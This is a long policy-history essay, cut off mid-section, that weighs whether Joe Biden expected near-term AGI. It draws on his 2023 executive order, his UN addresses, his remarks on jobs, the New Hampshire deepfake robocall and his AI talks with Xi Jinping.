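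The way Biden talked about the law is better evidence. He mentioned a nation at war and a pandemic when he could have said only that companies would have to file reports, so he evidently wanted people to see AI as an emergency of that order, or as something that could become one. He did not say when the danger might come, and the comparison fits a terrorist using a chatbot in spring 2024 as well as a machine smarter than its makers in 2027.

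That same day, Biden (2023) wrote to Congress that he was using a second emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He was using it to require American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. He didn't mention this in the speech.

### The telescope and the fake Biden

Most of the speech sounds prepared, but Biden seems to have departed from the text at least twice, and those passages suggest what had struck him personally. The first was about the Webb telescope. He said he had seen something on his phone and thought, "My God, what is this? Science fiction." When the audience laughed, he insisted he was serious. He had probably seen the telescope's pictures of distant galaxies. AI helps astronomers handle the telescope's data, but he was marveling at the telescope at least as much as at AI.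 In June he had used "science fiction" to describe machines that think for themselves.

The second was about deepfakes. Biden said he had watched one of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" He started to say that a cloned voice could fool someone, then stopped, said "I was going to say your family", and changed it to "fool you". That is about as clear a sign as a transcript can give that he departed from the script. He called the technology "mind-blowing", which fits what Reed told reporters about Biden's reaction to voice cloning.

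In both cases he was talking about something he had seen himself, and he didn't treat it as a sign of what AI might do next. He was clearly willing to depart from his prepared text that afternoon, so if a forecast of human-level AI had impressed him as much as the deepfake did, this would have been a natural time to mention it. His not mentioning one doesn't show that he had no opinion about AGI.

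### Stronger AI or present harms

People who expected very powerful AI soon could find a lot to like in the order. Its reporting rule applied to models bigger than almost any in existence and covered deception and self-copying. The rule was also one of the few parts of the order that put new duties on private companies, since most of the rest gave tasks and guidance to federal agencies. Biden put safety first in the speech and used an emergency law to back it up.

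The deadlines are weaker evidence. A senior official told reporters that the tightest deadlines, 90 days, were for some of the safety and security actions, according to MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO*. But the order allowed only 30 days to start assessing AI in transportation and 45 to begin planning a hiring surge, and neither task addressed the greatest dangers.

The speech was mostly about harms people were already suffering, such as addictive apps, cloned voices and biased housing decisions. Even in the first point, Biden's specific examples were weapons and hacking, and hacking doesn't require AGI. Vice President Harris, who introduced him, listed "algorithmic discrimination, data privacy violations, and deep fakes" as the threats they had set out to address before the chatbot boom. The audience may explain some of this emphasis. Boak and O'Brien reported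 that labor and civil rights groups had put significant pressure on the White House to deal with AI's real-world harms, and Biden greeted leaders from both movements in the room.

Biden's strongest statements don't settle the matter. He said he could think of "no greater change" in his life than the one AI might bring. He was born in 1942, so this ranked it above the atomic bomb and the internet. But he was talking about AI's potential, and his examples were exploring the universe, fighting climate change and ending cancer "as we know it". He also said that decisions made "in the very near term" would set the course for "the next decades", but that timing applies to the decisions, and their effects could take much longer.

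Near the end, Biden spoke of God-given rights that "no creation can take away". The phrase is more likely a speechwriter's play on the word "Creator" than a hint at machines ruling people. He stumbled, first saying "no creator", which suggests he was reading.

The order is good evidence that someone in the White House was preparing for much stronger AI, but the speech does little to show that Biden expected AGI soon. He didn't describe a machine that could do most mental work or say when one might arrive, although doing so would have been a powerful argument for the order. He probably cared about the harms he listed and also accepted advice that the government should monitor much larger models. Even someone who saw only a one-in-twenty chance of AGI by 2030 would want reports on such models.

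### The revocation

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order is the 59th of 78 Biden actions listed for cancellation in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which also includes a letter from that March in which Trump confirmed the revocation to Congress.

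The Congressional Research Service noted in December 2023 that Congress could write parts of the order into law. Congress never did so with the reporting rule, and the privacy bill that Biden asked for in the East Room would not have preserved that rule.

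## The United Nations addresses of 2023 and 2024

Biden spoke about AI at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2023, six weeks before he signed the executive order, and again a year later in his last speech there. The two speeches are useful to compare because the venue, audience and format were nearly the same.

| | September 19, 2023 | September 24, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Words on AI | 148 of about 3,560 (4 percent) | 346 of about 3,200 (11 percent) |
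| Place in the speech | A third of the way in, between reform of international bodies and regional partnerships | Last policy subject, just before democracy and his own departure |
| Words in the main passage on climate | About 365 | About 55 |

The part of the 2024 speech counted as being about AI starts with two sentences on preparing for the future, including Biden's prediction of more technological change in "2 to 10 years" than in the last 50. Without those sentences, AI's share of the speech is just under 10 percent. Biden's *Remarks* (2024), a timed transcript, gives the speech's length as about 24 and a half minutes, so he spent roughly 2 minutes and 40 seconds on AI.

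The climate figures overstate the change in Biden's priorities, because he had a separate climate speech scheduled for the afternoon of his 2024 address. As an outgoing president, he also had an obvious reason to discuss what his successors would face. But he could have chosen subjects other than AI to do that, and AI's share of the speech more than doubled.

### 2023: who governs whom

AI was a minor topic when Biden's aides previewed the 2023 speech for reporters. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials to Preview the President's Engagements* (2023), they listed the main themes as the UN Charter, reform of international organizations, climate, development, human rights and Ukraine. One of them mentioned AI only when a reporter asked about the other permanent members of the Security Council, whose leaders were all staying away. The official cited AI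 as an example of the useful work going on that week.

AI was a minor part of the speech too. Biden first went through his plans for the Security Council, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. He said this was "only half of the picture" and that countries also had to "confront new challenges". He gave AI as his first example, then moved on to a migration agreement in the Western Hemisphere.

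He began by saying that technologies such as AI held "both enormous potential and enormous peril", much as he had told the company heads in May. The only peril he then described was that AI might become one of the "weapons of oppression". He presumably meant governments using it to watch and control people, which some could already do in 2023.

He then said the United States was working with other countries on rules to make sure AI was safe before its release to the public. He had been asking for safety before release since April. The work was unfinished, and the most he could point to so far was a set of voluntary promises from AI companies.

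Biden then said that people had to govern this technology, and "not the other way around, having it govern us". Fox Business used the line in its headline, *President Biden warns UN to 'make sure' AI does not 'govern us'*. Taken literally, the line describes machines in charge of people. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned from the same podium a few days later that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans", according to *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of transcripts on the web forum LessWrong. Biden had told reporters in June about people in the industry who feared something similar, so he may have had that possibility in mind.

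A milder reading is more likely. Politicians often say such things about technologies that change society faster than governments can respond. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told the same Assembly that technology should serve humanity "and not vice versa", and she was mainly worried about jobs and the concentration of wealth. Biden's own government used his line in the milder sense six months later, when the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, repeated it while introducing a resolution on AI. Her next point, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, was about AI-generated content in elections.

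Biden finished by promising to work on AI through the UN and directly with other leaders, "including our competitors", by which he must have mainly meant China. The remaining fifth or so of the passage was encouragement, with Biden saying "It's going to take all of us."

Biden gave no dates in his 2023 address. Diplomatic caution seems an insufficient explanation, since other speakers at the General Assembly that week discussed short timelines for AI. Netanyahu said the world might have "but a few years" to adapt to it. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said the leading companies wanted to build superintelligence, which he described as AI that strives to surpass human intelligence in every possible way, and that some of the people working on it thought it was "just a few years away". Dowden was reporting an opinion, as Biden had done with the cadets, but he included the timing.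 He also had a particular reason to raise the subject, since Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. Malta's speaker, by contrast, complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over".

### The year between

By the time Biden returned to the UN in 2024, he had signed the executive order and governments had endorsed several documents about AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes these documents. At the British summit in November 2023, the United States, China and many others recognized that the most capable models could be dangerous, particularly in cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation. In May 2024, 16 companies made safety promises at a second summit in Seoul. Two days before Biden's speech, the UN adopted a Global Digital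 Compact, in which countries agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and regularly discuss how to govern it.

Biden mentioned none of these to the Assembly in 2024. He took credit for two other documents, both American initiatives.

#### The General Assembly resolution

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on March 21, 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 other countries backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The resolution is not binding, as SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* noted.

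The wording is gentle even for a nonbinding text. In the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the Assembly resolves to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't, and calls on members to help poorer ones with funding, training and technology. It "encourages" them to do most of the rest, "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities. This includes:

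- writing national rules for AI
- testing systems for risks before anyone deploys them
- labeling AI-made content where that is technically feasible
- protecting personal data and reducing bias
- studying what AI does to labor markets and helping workers it harms

In the firmest passage, the Assembly calls on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. It leaves each country to decide which systems those are.

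The resolution covers only civilian AI. The risks it lists include discrimination, invasion of privacy, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", but not AI that escapes human control. It refers to the "rapid acceleration" of AI and the "urgency" of reaching a global consensus, so it plainly assumes fast progress. The consensus was meant mostly to help AI serve the UN's development goals, such as ending poverty.

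#### The declaration on military use

The second document is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States unveiled it in The Hague in February 2023, and few countries signed up. Palayer and Bruun report that some objected to a provision on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, because they thought it made nuclear weapons look legitimate. American officials took the provision out, and a revised version came out that November. (Nuclear command came up again in Biden's talks with China's president, Xi Jinping.)

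*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) prints the full text of the declaration, which Steene helped develop, with a commentary. Countries that endorse the declaration say they will carry out ten measures. Their armed forces should check that their AI complies with the laws of war, and senior officials should oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. The armed forces should also train the people who operate AI not to trust it blindly, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep records that their own auditors can inspect. Endorsing countries also promise to publish some information about how they are carrying out the measures and to keep meeting. Like the resolution, the declaration is not legally binding.

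Under one measure in the declaration, armed forces should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior". Steene and Jenks illustrate this with the equipment that destroys a space rocket when it veers off course. That is a very old kind of machine failure, so the measure need not be a response to fears of runaway AI. Under another measure, every military AI system should have "explicit, well-defined uses". This makes sense for a program that identifies tanks or sorts satellite photographs. It would be an odd requirement for AGI, which is meant to do almost anything, so the declaration was probably written with tools for particular jobs in mind.

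Biden loosely described this document as a declaration on "the Responsible Use of AI", leaving out the word "military", and said that 60 countries had joined. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the number of endorsements at 54 that March, and Palayer and Bruun put it at 58 by the end of the year. He may have been rounding up or thinking of the March meeting, which drew people from 60 countries. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* reported that China was not among the endorsers when the revised version came out.

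### 2024: life, work and war

In the White House's *Background Press Call on President Biden's Engagements at UNGA* (2024), Biden's aides this time included AI in their opening list of themes, but it came last, after climate, humanitarian aid and the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. Biden gave it a bigger role in his speech. Early on, he asked the other leaders a series of questions and said he would take up each in turn. They concerned aggression, war, global problems such as hunger and disease, and finally whether countries would "plan now" for revolutionary new technologies.

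In his 2024 address, Biden predicted that AI would change "our ways of life, our ways of work, and our ways of war". He sounded less certain about the benefits, saying that AI "could" speed up science as never before and that much of it "could" make people's lives better.

Biden had not mentioned war or work in his earlier UN remarks on AI, though he had told the cadets in 2023 that AI might change the character of conflict. He did not say how work would change. His sentence about life, work and war covers nearly everything people do, so it comes closer than anything in the 2023 speech to treating AI as a general technology. But electricity also changed all three without doing anyone's thinking, so the sentence does not distinguish AI from earlier technologies.

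#### Four risks

Biden then named four "profound risks": deepfakes, disinformation, novel pathogens and bioweapons. These amount to two risks, since a deepfake is one way to spread disinformation and a novel pathogen could be used in a bioweapon. The two differ greatly in scale, because a faked video might swing an election, while an engineered disease could kill millions of people.

The important addition in 2024 was biological risk. In 2023 Biden had told the Assembly about AI's "most profound risks" without naming any. He had raised biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers at the October 2023 signing, but of these he repeated only the biological one in the 2024 address. He also left out bias and privacy, which he had raised regularly in his 2023 speeches.

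Biden's mention of bioweapons shows that he was willing to talk to the world about AI contributing to a catastrophe, but not that he expected AGI. Palayer and Bruun describe the usual worry as AI helping malicious people get the knowledge they need to make and use banned weapons. A model could do that if it were very good at biology and could guide beginners, even if it couldn't run a company. Designing a new disease would take more skill, but still in one field.

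#### Two questions

Biden said the resolution and the declaration were "just the tip of the iceberg" of what governments needed to do. He admitted that nobody had all the answers and offered two questions "with humility."

Biden's first question was how the international community should govern AI. He said that countries and companies were racing to "uncertain frontiers" and that the effort to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy had to be equally urgent. As AI grew more powerful, it also had to become "more responsive to our collective needs and values".

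By "responsive" in that last phrase, Biden seems to have meant that AI should serve poor countries as well as rich ones. His next two sentences were about sharing the benefits fairly and narrowing "digital divides", which were also the main concerns of the resolution. An AI researcher might instead read the phrase as a description of alignment, the problem of getting a powerful system to pursue what people want.

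The second question was whether AI would support the principles that human life has value and that everyone deserves dignity. Biden focused on dictators rather than on machines that make human effort worthless or weapons that choose whom to kill. He said AI must not give dictators "more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. He had expressed the same fear in 2023, that people would use AI to oppress others. The point led into the end of the speech, where he called democracy the central cause of his presidency.

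He did not answer either question. He had just offered $500 million and a million doses of vaccine to fight mpox, a disease then spreading in Africa, and asked other countries to match the offer. He proposed no treaty, organization, funding or deadline for AI, and he dropped his 2023 line about safety before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Biden's Farewell to a Tense United Nations* (2024) observed that he "did not delve into the competing interests" at stake. Those interests were easy to see that week, when Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the Assembly of an "oligopoly of knowledge" and of the power of AI companies based mostly in rich countries, many of them in the United States.

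#### "No greater test"

Biden closed the passage by saying that there "may well be no greater test of our leadership" in the coming years than the handling of AI. He stumbled over the words twice, which suggests that he was reading them.

The claim was a strong one to make to people then dealing with wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. But he hedged it, and "no greater" allows for other tests just as great. About fifteen minutes earlier, he had used the word "test" for something else, saying "Our task, our test" was to keep the forces holding the world together stronger than those pulling it apart.

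### How the press and analysts took it

Most of the 2024 coverage was about subjects other than AI. End and Kemp (2024) opened *Biden pleads for democracy in emotional UN farewell* with his decision to give up power. Madhani, Lee and Miller (2024) led *Biden in farewell U.N. address says peace still possible in conflicts* with the Middle East. Near the top, they summed up his concern about AI as its potential use "for repression", and further down they added disinformation and respect for human life. This was a fair summary of the speech, given how Biden spent his time.

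Other reports gave AI more attention. Roll Call's *Biden warns about AI's 'risks,' forces of 'retreat' in final UN address* called Biden's warnings about AI perhaps the "most-surprising" in the speech, although he had been giving similar ones for a year and a half. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Presses World Leaders to Counter AI's Most Extreme Risks* (2024) opened with changes in how nations wage war, then turned to disinformation and engineered diseases. Biden had not raised the risk of losing control of AI, which some AI researchers would call the most extreme.

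As with his remarks to the cadets, news coverage dropped some of Biden's hedges. Michigan Public (2024) ran an NPR report with the subheading "Biden said AI is the greatest test for world leaders". In *Biden to UN* (2024), Axios wrote that he expected the coming burst of technological change "thanks largely to AI". Biden had mentioned AI and technological change together without saying that one would cause the other. Axios was probably right about what he meant, since he had told the audience at the October signing that AI would speed up technological change.

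Policy analysts disagreed about how alarmed Biden was. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had opened the day's debate by naming two existential threats, climate change and the rapid advance of technology, particularly AI. Just Security's *AI at UNGA79* also put Biden under the heading of existential threats and said he had "echoed" Guterres. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024) reported instead that the United States had stressed AI's "dual nature", its promise for science as well as its risks. Digital Watch was closer to what Biden said, because he never used the word "existential". The word may not have meant much, since Thomas-Greenfield had said in March that AI posed "existential" challenges and had given deepfakes as her example.

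### A race to "uncertain frontiers"

The best evidence that Biden expected AGI soon is the race he described in 2024. People who expect AGI soon often describe companies and countries racing ahead while safety struggles to keep up. He also used "frontier", the industry's word for its most capable models, so whoever wrote the line had probably been following what the leading companies were trying to build.

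Biden's description of AI development as a race doesn't imply that he expected it to reach a particular point by a particular date. Companies also raced to build smartphones, and a race can be urgent because the winner gets rich or gains a military advantage. Biden called the frontiers "uncertain", so he was not claiming to know where the race would lead. He also wanted safety work to be as urgent as the race, which compares their speeds and doesn't require a timeline.

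Biden's statement that "Nothing is certain about how AI will evolve" is evidence on the other side, but it is weaker than it looks. Someone who thought there was a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2028 could sincerely say the same. Modesty was also good tactics for a president who wanted other countries' help in governing an industry that American companies led. The statement makes it less likely that Biden was *confident* AGI would arrive soon, but he could still have thought it probable.

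His silence about AGI is more telling. He devoted more than twice as many words to AI as in 2023, and he was speaking to an audience whose cooperation he would have needed if he thought AGI was a few years off. He was not running again, so he had less reason to fear looking foolish, although Harris was six weeks from an election and he would not have wanted to embarrass her. Guterres had already used the word "existential" that morning. Even so, Biden did not repeat the worry about AI overtaking human thinking that he had passed on to the cadets. The only timeframe he gave was for technological change in general.

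The 2024 speech is better evidence that AI had risen in Biden's priorities. In June 2023 he had ranked global warming above AI as a threat to humanity. In September 2024 he told world leaders that they might face no greater test than AI. A test is not quite the same as a threat, and a speechwriter may have wanted a strong line to end the passage, but his staff could just as easily have written the same line about climate change or the war in Ukraine.

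## Remarks on jobs, workers and faked voices

Biden told the United Nations in 2024 that AI would change "our ways of work", but he didn't say how. At home he often talked about jobs but rarely connected them to AI, which suggests he didn't see AI mainly as a labor issue.

### The State of the Union

In his February 2023 *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Biden (2023) talked at length about lost jobs but never mentioned AI. He blamed the losses on decades of companies moving factories overseas. He said people had lost "pride, our sense of self-worth" along with the work, and quoted his father's saying that a job is about dignity more than a paycheck. His answers were new factories, stronger unions and an end to the noncompete agreements that he said bound 30 million workers. The limits he wanted on technology companies concerned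 personal data, children and unfair competition, not jobs.

In this account, people had caused the damage and could undo it, and machines played no part. Biden said jobs were coming back "because of choices we made". A president who thought about lost work this way would naturally see AI as one more thing employers might misuse, and that October he warned that they might use it to "shortchange" workers.

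By the time of the next address, in March 2024, Biden had signed the executive order. *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (Biden, 2024) has 16 words on AI, in a list of requests to both parties near the end, between children's privacy and the care of veterans. One sentence was about AI's promise and peril, and the other asked Congress to ban AI voice impersonations. He spent far longer on an auto plant in Belvidere, Illinois, that had been about to close, and he had Shawn Fain, the president of the autoworkers' union, stand up in the gallery. He said nothing about how AI might affect autoworkers' jobs or any others.

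### The Hollywood contracts

Biden had already linked AI to a labor dispute once, in a written statement. In September 2023, the Writers Guild of America reached a tentative deal with the studios after a strike. TheWrap's *President Biden Applauds WGA-AMPTP Deal* reported that the two sides had deadlocked over AI and over how many writers a show should employ. In *Statement from President Joe Biden on Tentative Agreement*, Biden (2023) praised the deal, "including assurances related to artificial intelligence", as proof of the power of collective bargaining. When the actors settled that November, Biden (2023), in *Statement on the Tentative Agreement*, again praised bargaining and the pay and benefits it had won.

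Biden's statement on the writers, though only a written release, is the clearest case of him treating AI as a labor issue. He is fairly relaxed about it, presenting AI as a contract term that workers and employers can settle if both negotiate in good faith.

Bargaining only works while the employer needs the workers. The writers could shut down production because the studios had no other way to get scripts. If software could write them just as well, a strike would cost the studios much less, and the union would have little to bargain with. Unions are therefore much more useful against AI that changes or worsens jobs than against AI that can do most of them. Someone who expected the second kind might still want strong unions until it arrived, but would probably want something else as well.

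### The visit to Racine

Biden's longest remarks on AI and work came on May 8, 2024, at a technical college near Racine, Wisconsin. Microsoft was spending $3.3 billion on a data center in the area, on the site where Donald Trump had celebrated a Foxconn factory that was supposed to bring 13,000 jobs but never materialized. An electrical workers' union official introduced Biden, and the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, was in the audience. In *Remarks in Sturtevant, Wisconsin*, Biden (2024) said that people called him the most pro-union president in history and that he made "no apologies for it".

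He described AI almost entirely as a source of jobs:

- 2,300 union construction jobs to build the center
- 2,000 permanent jobs in it
- training for 200 students a year at the college, for data and IT work at Microsoft
- "a hundred thousand jobs over time"

The last figure is 50 times the number of permanent jobs at the center. Biden attributed it to "the boss", apparently Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and didn't say where the jobs would be or when they would appear. Fortune reported that Smith expected the construction jobs by the end of the year.

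Nearly all the job figures were for building AI and keeping it running. Biden called the finished system one of the most powerful in the world but didn't discuss how many jobs it might do instead of people. He said AI was already driving change "in every part of American life". He also promised workers "a seat at the table" in decisions about the technology and said he would defend their right to a fair wage and to organize. That promise closely follows a sentence from the October signing, so it was probably a stock line by then.

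He also said he had met "the leading architects of AI" around the world. Eleven months earlier he had used nearly the same phrase for the people who were worried about AI getting out of hand, but he did not mention that worry in Racine.

The speech is much better evidence of how Biden wanted voters to think about AI than of what he privately expected. He gave it in a swing state in an election year, and a candidate would be unlikely to tell a town that had already lost its factories that the next jobs might vanish too. It was formally a White House event, but a Biden campaign official told reporters it would highlight the contrast with Trump's failures, and GZERO Media's *Joe Biden starts to campaign on AI* called the project "good business, and better politics". Biden's support for sending teenagers into data and IT jobs is therefore only weak evidence that he didn't expect AGI within a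 few years, even though those jobs are largely mental work that AGI could do. (Some data center jobs involve handling equipment and might last longer.)

### The Labor Department's principles

Eight days later the administration published eight principles for employers that use AI and companies that develop it. Biden doesn't seem to have made a statement about them. The White House (2024) list of releases for May 16 includes an unsigned fact sheet on the principles and a statement in Biden's name about a Supreme Court ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Department of Labor's *Biden-Harris administration announces groundbreaking AI principles for worker well-being* (2024) quotes only Julie Su, the acting labor secretary.

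The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Unveils Critical Steps to Protect Workers* (2024) calls the principles a "guiding framework" for businesses to adapt as they see fit. Under the principles, AI should "assist, complement, and enable workers", and workers should have a say in how their employers choose and use it. Employers should be open about using AI, keep people in charge of it, respect labor rights and limit the data they collect on staff. Microsoft and the job site Indeed had agreed to adopt the principles "as appropriate to their workplace".

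Only one of the eight principles deals directly with people whose jobs AI changes or eliminates. Under it, employers should support or retrain workers "during job transitions related to AI". Retraining depends on there being other work to move into, which is a reasonable assumption if AI takes over only some jobs, but a much less safe one if AI can learn the new job too. Bloomberg Government's *Humans Should Oversee AI at Work, White House Tells Employers* noted that worries about displacement, surveillance and discrimination were growing at the time. The principles offer more on surveillance and discrimination than on displacement.

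### Mass replacement

Biden never described AI taking over most human work in these remarks, and he gave no number or timescale for job losses. His strongest word was "disrupt", which he used in July 2023 and again at the October signing. Otherwise, he expected AI to change work, as he said at the United Nations, or to create it, as he said in Racine.

AGI would make it possible to replace workers on a huge scale, though mass unemployment might not follow, because AGI might be expensive, the law might reserve some jobs for people, and customers might prefer a human teacher or nurse. By Biden's own account of what a job means, replacement on that scale would threaten people's dignity as well as their income, and it is hard to think of a danger better suited to his politics. His silence about it suggests that he either didn't expect it soon or thought it too alarming to raise. The second explanation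 is much more convincing for his remarks in Racine than for the signing ceremony, which took place a year before the election and in front of people who worked on AI.

The main speeches have little about work of any kind:

| Speech | What Biden said about AI and work |
|---|---|
| July 2023, company commitments | One sentence on the power to "disrupt jobs and industries" |
| September 2023, United Nations | Nothing |
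| October 2023, signing of the order | Three sentences (73 words), in a fourth point that workers share with consumers |
| September 2024, United Nations | "our ways of work" |
| January 2025, farewell address | "how we work" |

Biden's major speeches suggest that he did not see AI mainly as a labor issue. He usually mentioned work when discussing AI but never put it first. In his 2023 United Nations address, he left workers out of his remarks on AI but mentioned them three times elsewhere, for example as people whom trade rules should protect, so he wasn't avoiding labor in front of foreign leaders. He treated AI more as a labor issue when campaigning, and in Racine work was the whole point.

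At the October signing, Biden spent about 200 words on faked audio and video, nearly three times as many as on AI and workers. Some of those words were jokes about a fake of himself, three months before someone used a different one against him.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The voice used "malarkey", one of his favorite words, to dismiss Republican efforts to win over Democratic voters. It also told people to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. The White House confirmed the next day that the call was fake.

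*Forfeiture Order* (2024), a ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, describes how the voice was faked. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, wrote the script. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew something about AI. The magician ran it through ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions, the first by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

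Kramer then sent the recording to a calling company with a list of likely Democratic voters. He deliberately set the caller ID to the number of a former state party chair who was running a campaign to get Democrats to write in Biden's name, so the calls seemed to come from the president's own supporters. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the company had placed 9,581 calls. Kramer later said he had been trying to show that AI needed rules.

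On February 8 the FCC confirmed that existing limits on robocalls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered voices made by AI. Its reason was similar to the one Biden gave in October, that a cloned voice can pass for a relative's. The agency acted in less than three weeks because it was interpreting a law Congress had already passed.

On March 7, Biden asked Congress to ban AI voice impersonations. Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations* (2024) connected the request to the robocall, which is likely given the timing, though he had been interested in faked voices for months. He didn't explain what the ban would cover. Taken literally, it would have applied to comedians as well as swindlers, which he presumably didn't intend.

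Even the wording of the sentence before it is uncertain. The official transcript has "Harness the promise of AI to protect us from peril", which makes AI the protector. VentureBeat's *Pres Biden calls upon Congress to ban AI voice impersonation* (2024), using a CBS News transcript, has "and protect us from its peril". The second version, in which AI is the danger, makes more sense just before a request for a ban, so Biden probably misspoke.

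In May the FCC proposed fining Kramer $6 million, its first proposed fine involving generative AI (Ramer and Swenson, 2024, *Political consultant behind fake Biden robocalls faces $6 million fine*). It also proposed fining Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, $2 million. Lingo settled in August for $1 million (WBUR, 2024, *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters*). In September the FCC imposed the full fine on Kramer, who had never offered it a real defense.

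That fine was for the false caller ID. The law the FCC used makes it illegal to disguise a caller's number in order to defraud or cause harm, regardless of the recording's content or whose voice is on it.

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that he admitted to arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. The League of Women Voters supported a civil suit against Kramer and three companies. The companies settled, and two acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

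Biden kept coming back to this harm, and he put deepfakes first when he listed AI's risks for the United Nations that September. It was a good example for him because he had experienced it and anyone with a telephone could understand it. A magician could use the necessary software in a little over an hour, and that software was nothing close to AGI.

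## Remarks on China, war and data centers

Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, twice in his last 14 months in office, and they discussed AI both times. In his public remarks on those occasions, he described AI as a risk that the two rival countries could manage together. By January 2025 he spoke of it mainly as an industry that America had to keep.

### Woodside, November 2023

The first of these meetings was on November 15, 2023, in Woodside, California, 16 days after Biden signed the executive order on AI safety. According to the White House's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2023), he told Xi at the start that AI was one of the global challenges that "demand our joint efforts", along with climate change and the drug trade.

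At a press conference that evening, Biden announced three results. China would help stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the two countries' armed forces would start talking again. The third result was on AI, where he said, "We're going to get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues," according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023).

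Biden explained the agreements on fentanyl and military communication much better than the one on AI. He said fentanyl killed more Americans aged 18 to 49 than guns, car accidents or anything else, and that accidents happen when militaries don't talk to each other. The only reason he gave for discussing AI was that "every major leader" he met wanted to talk about its impact. He then spoke of working out "what's dangerous and what's acceptable", which could refer to AI or to all three agreements. Reporters asked about Taiwan, fentanyl and Gaza, and whether he still considered Xi a dictator, but nobody asked about AI.

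His staff also published an official summary of the meeting, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). According to the summary, the two leaders agreed on the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments. Biden had spoken of AI in general, but his staff's word "advanced" suggests the most capable models, the same ones covered by the reporting rule in his order.

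Neither version gives much detail about the purpose of the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy research institute, called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and noted that its form and substance were unclear. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a brief report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave no details either.

### Lima, November 2024

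Biden and Xi met again on November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru, 11 days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that armed forces should develop AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

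Those are the staff's words too. In the eight minutes of the meeting that were open to the press, Biden said one sentence about AI, that the two countries had brought their experts together to discuss "risks and safety". The White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024) contains nothing from him about nuclear weapons or military AI. He may have raised both in private, but when a reporter suggested that officials had negotiated the nuclear statement in advance, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, did not dispute it. So although the statement is a good guide to Biden's policy, it is weak evidence of what he personally thought about AI.

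Sullivan explained the agreement to reporters afterwards in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He called it the first such statement by the United States and China and said they had not had it at Woodside. When a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to join a similar pledge in Seoul, Sullivan declined to explain why it had changed its mind. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that." His concern was a "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with strong AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He had no assurance that the Trump administration would build on the agreement.

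The agreement covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still analyze the radar data that a president sees before making that decision. The readout mentions no way for either country to check what the other is doing.

The danger the statement addresses doesn't require AGI. A crude program that launched missiles whenever its sensors reported an attack would also take the decision away from people, and the most likely disaster would be a launch triggered by a false alarm. People who worry about such systems often fear that a machine is too unreliable for the job, rather than too clever for its owners to control. Sullivan's answer about timing also makes it hard to read the statement as a response to AGI arriving within a few years, though he was talking only about nuclear weapons. The 2024 readout also refers simply to "the risks of AI systems", without the earlier word "advanced".

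Biden doesn't seem to have regarded the AI talks as one of his main achievements with China. When he reviewed the relationship in his State Department speech two months after Lima, he cited contact between the leaders and their militaries, climate change and fentanyl as examples of cooperation, but not AI.

### January 13, 2025: staying in the lead

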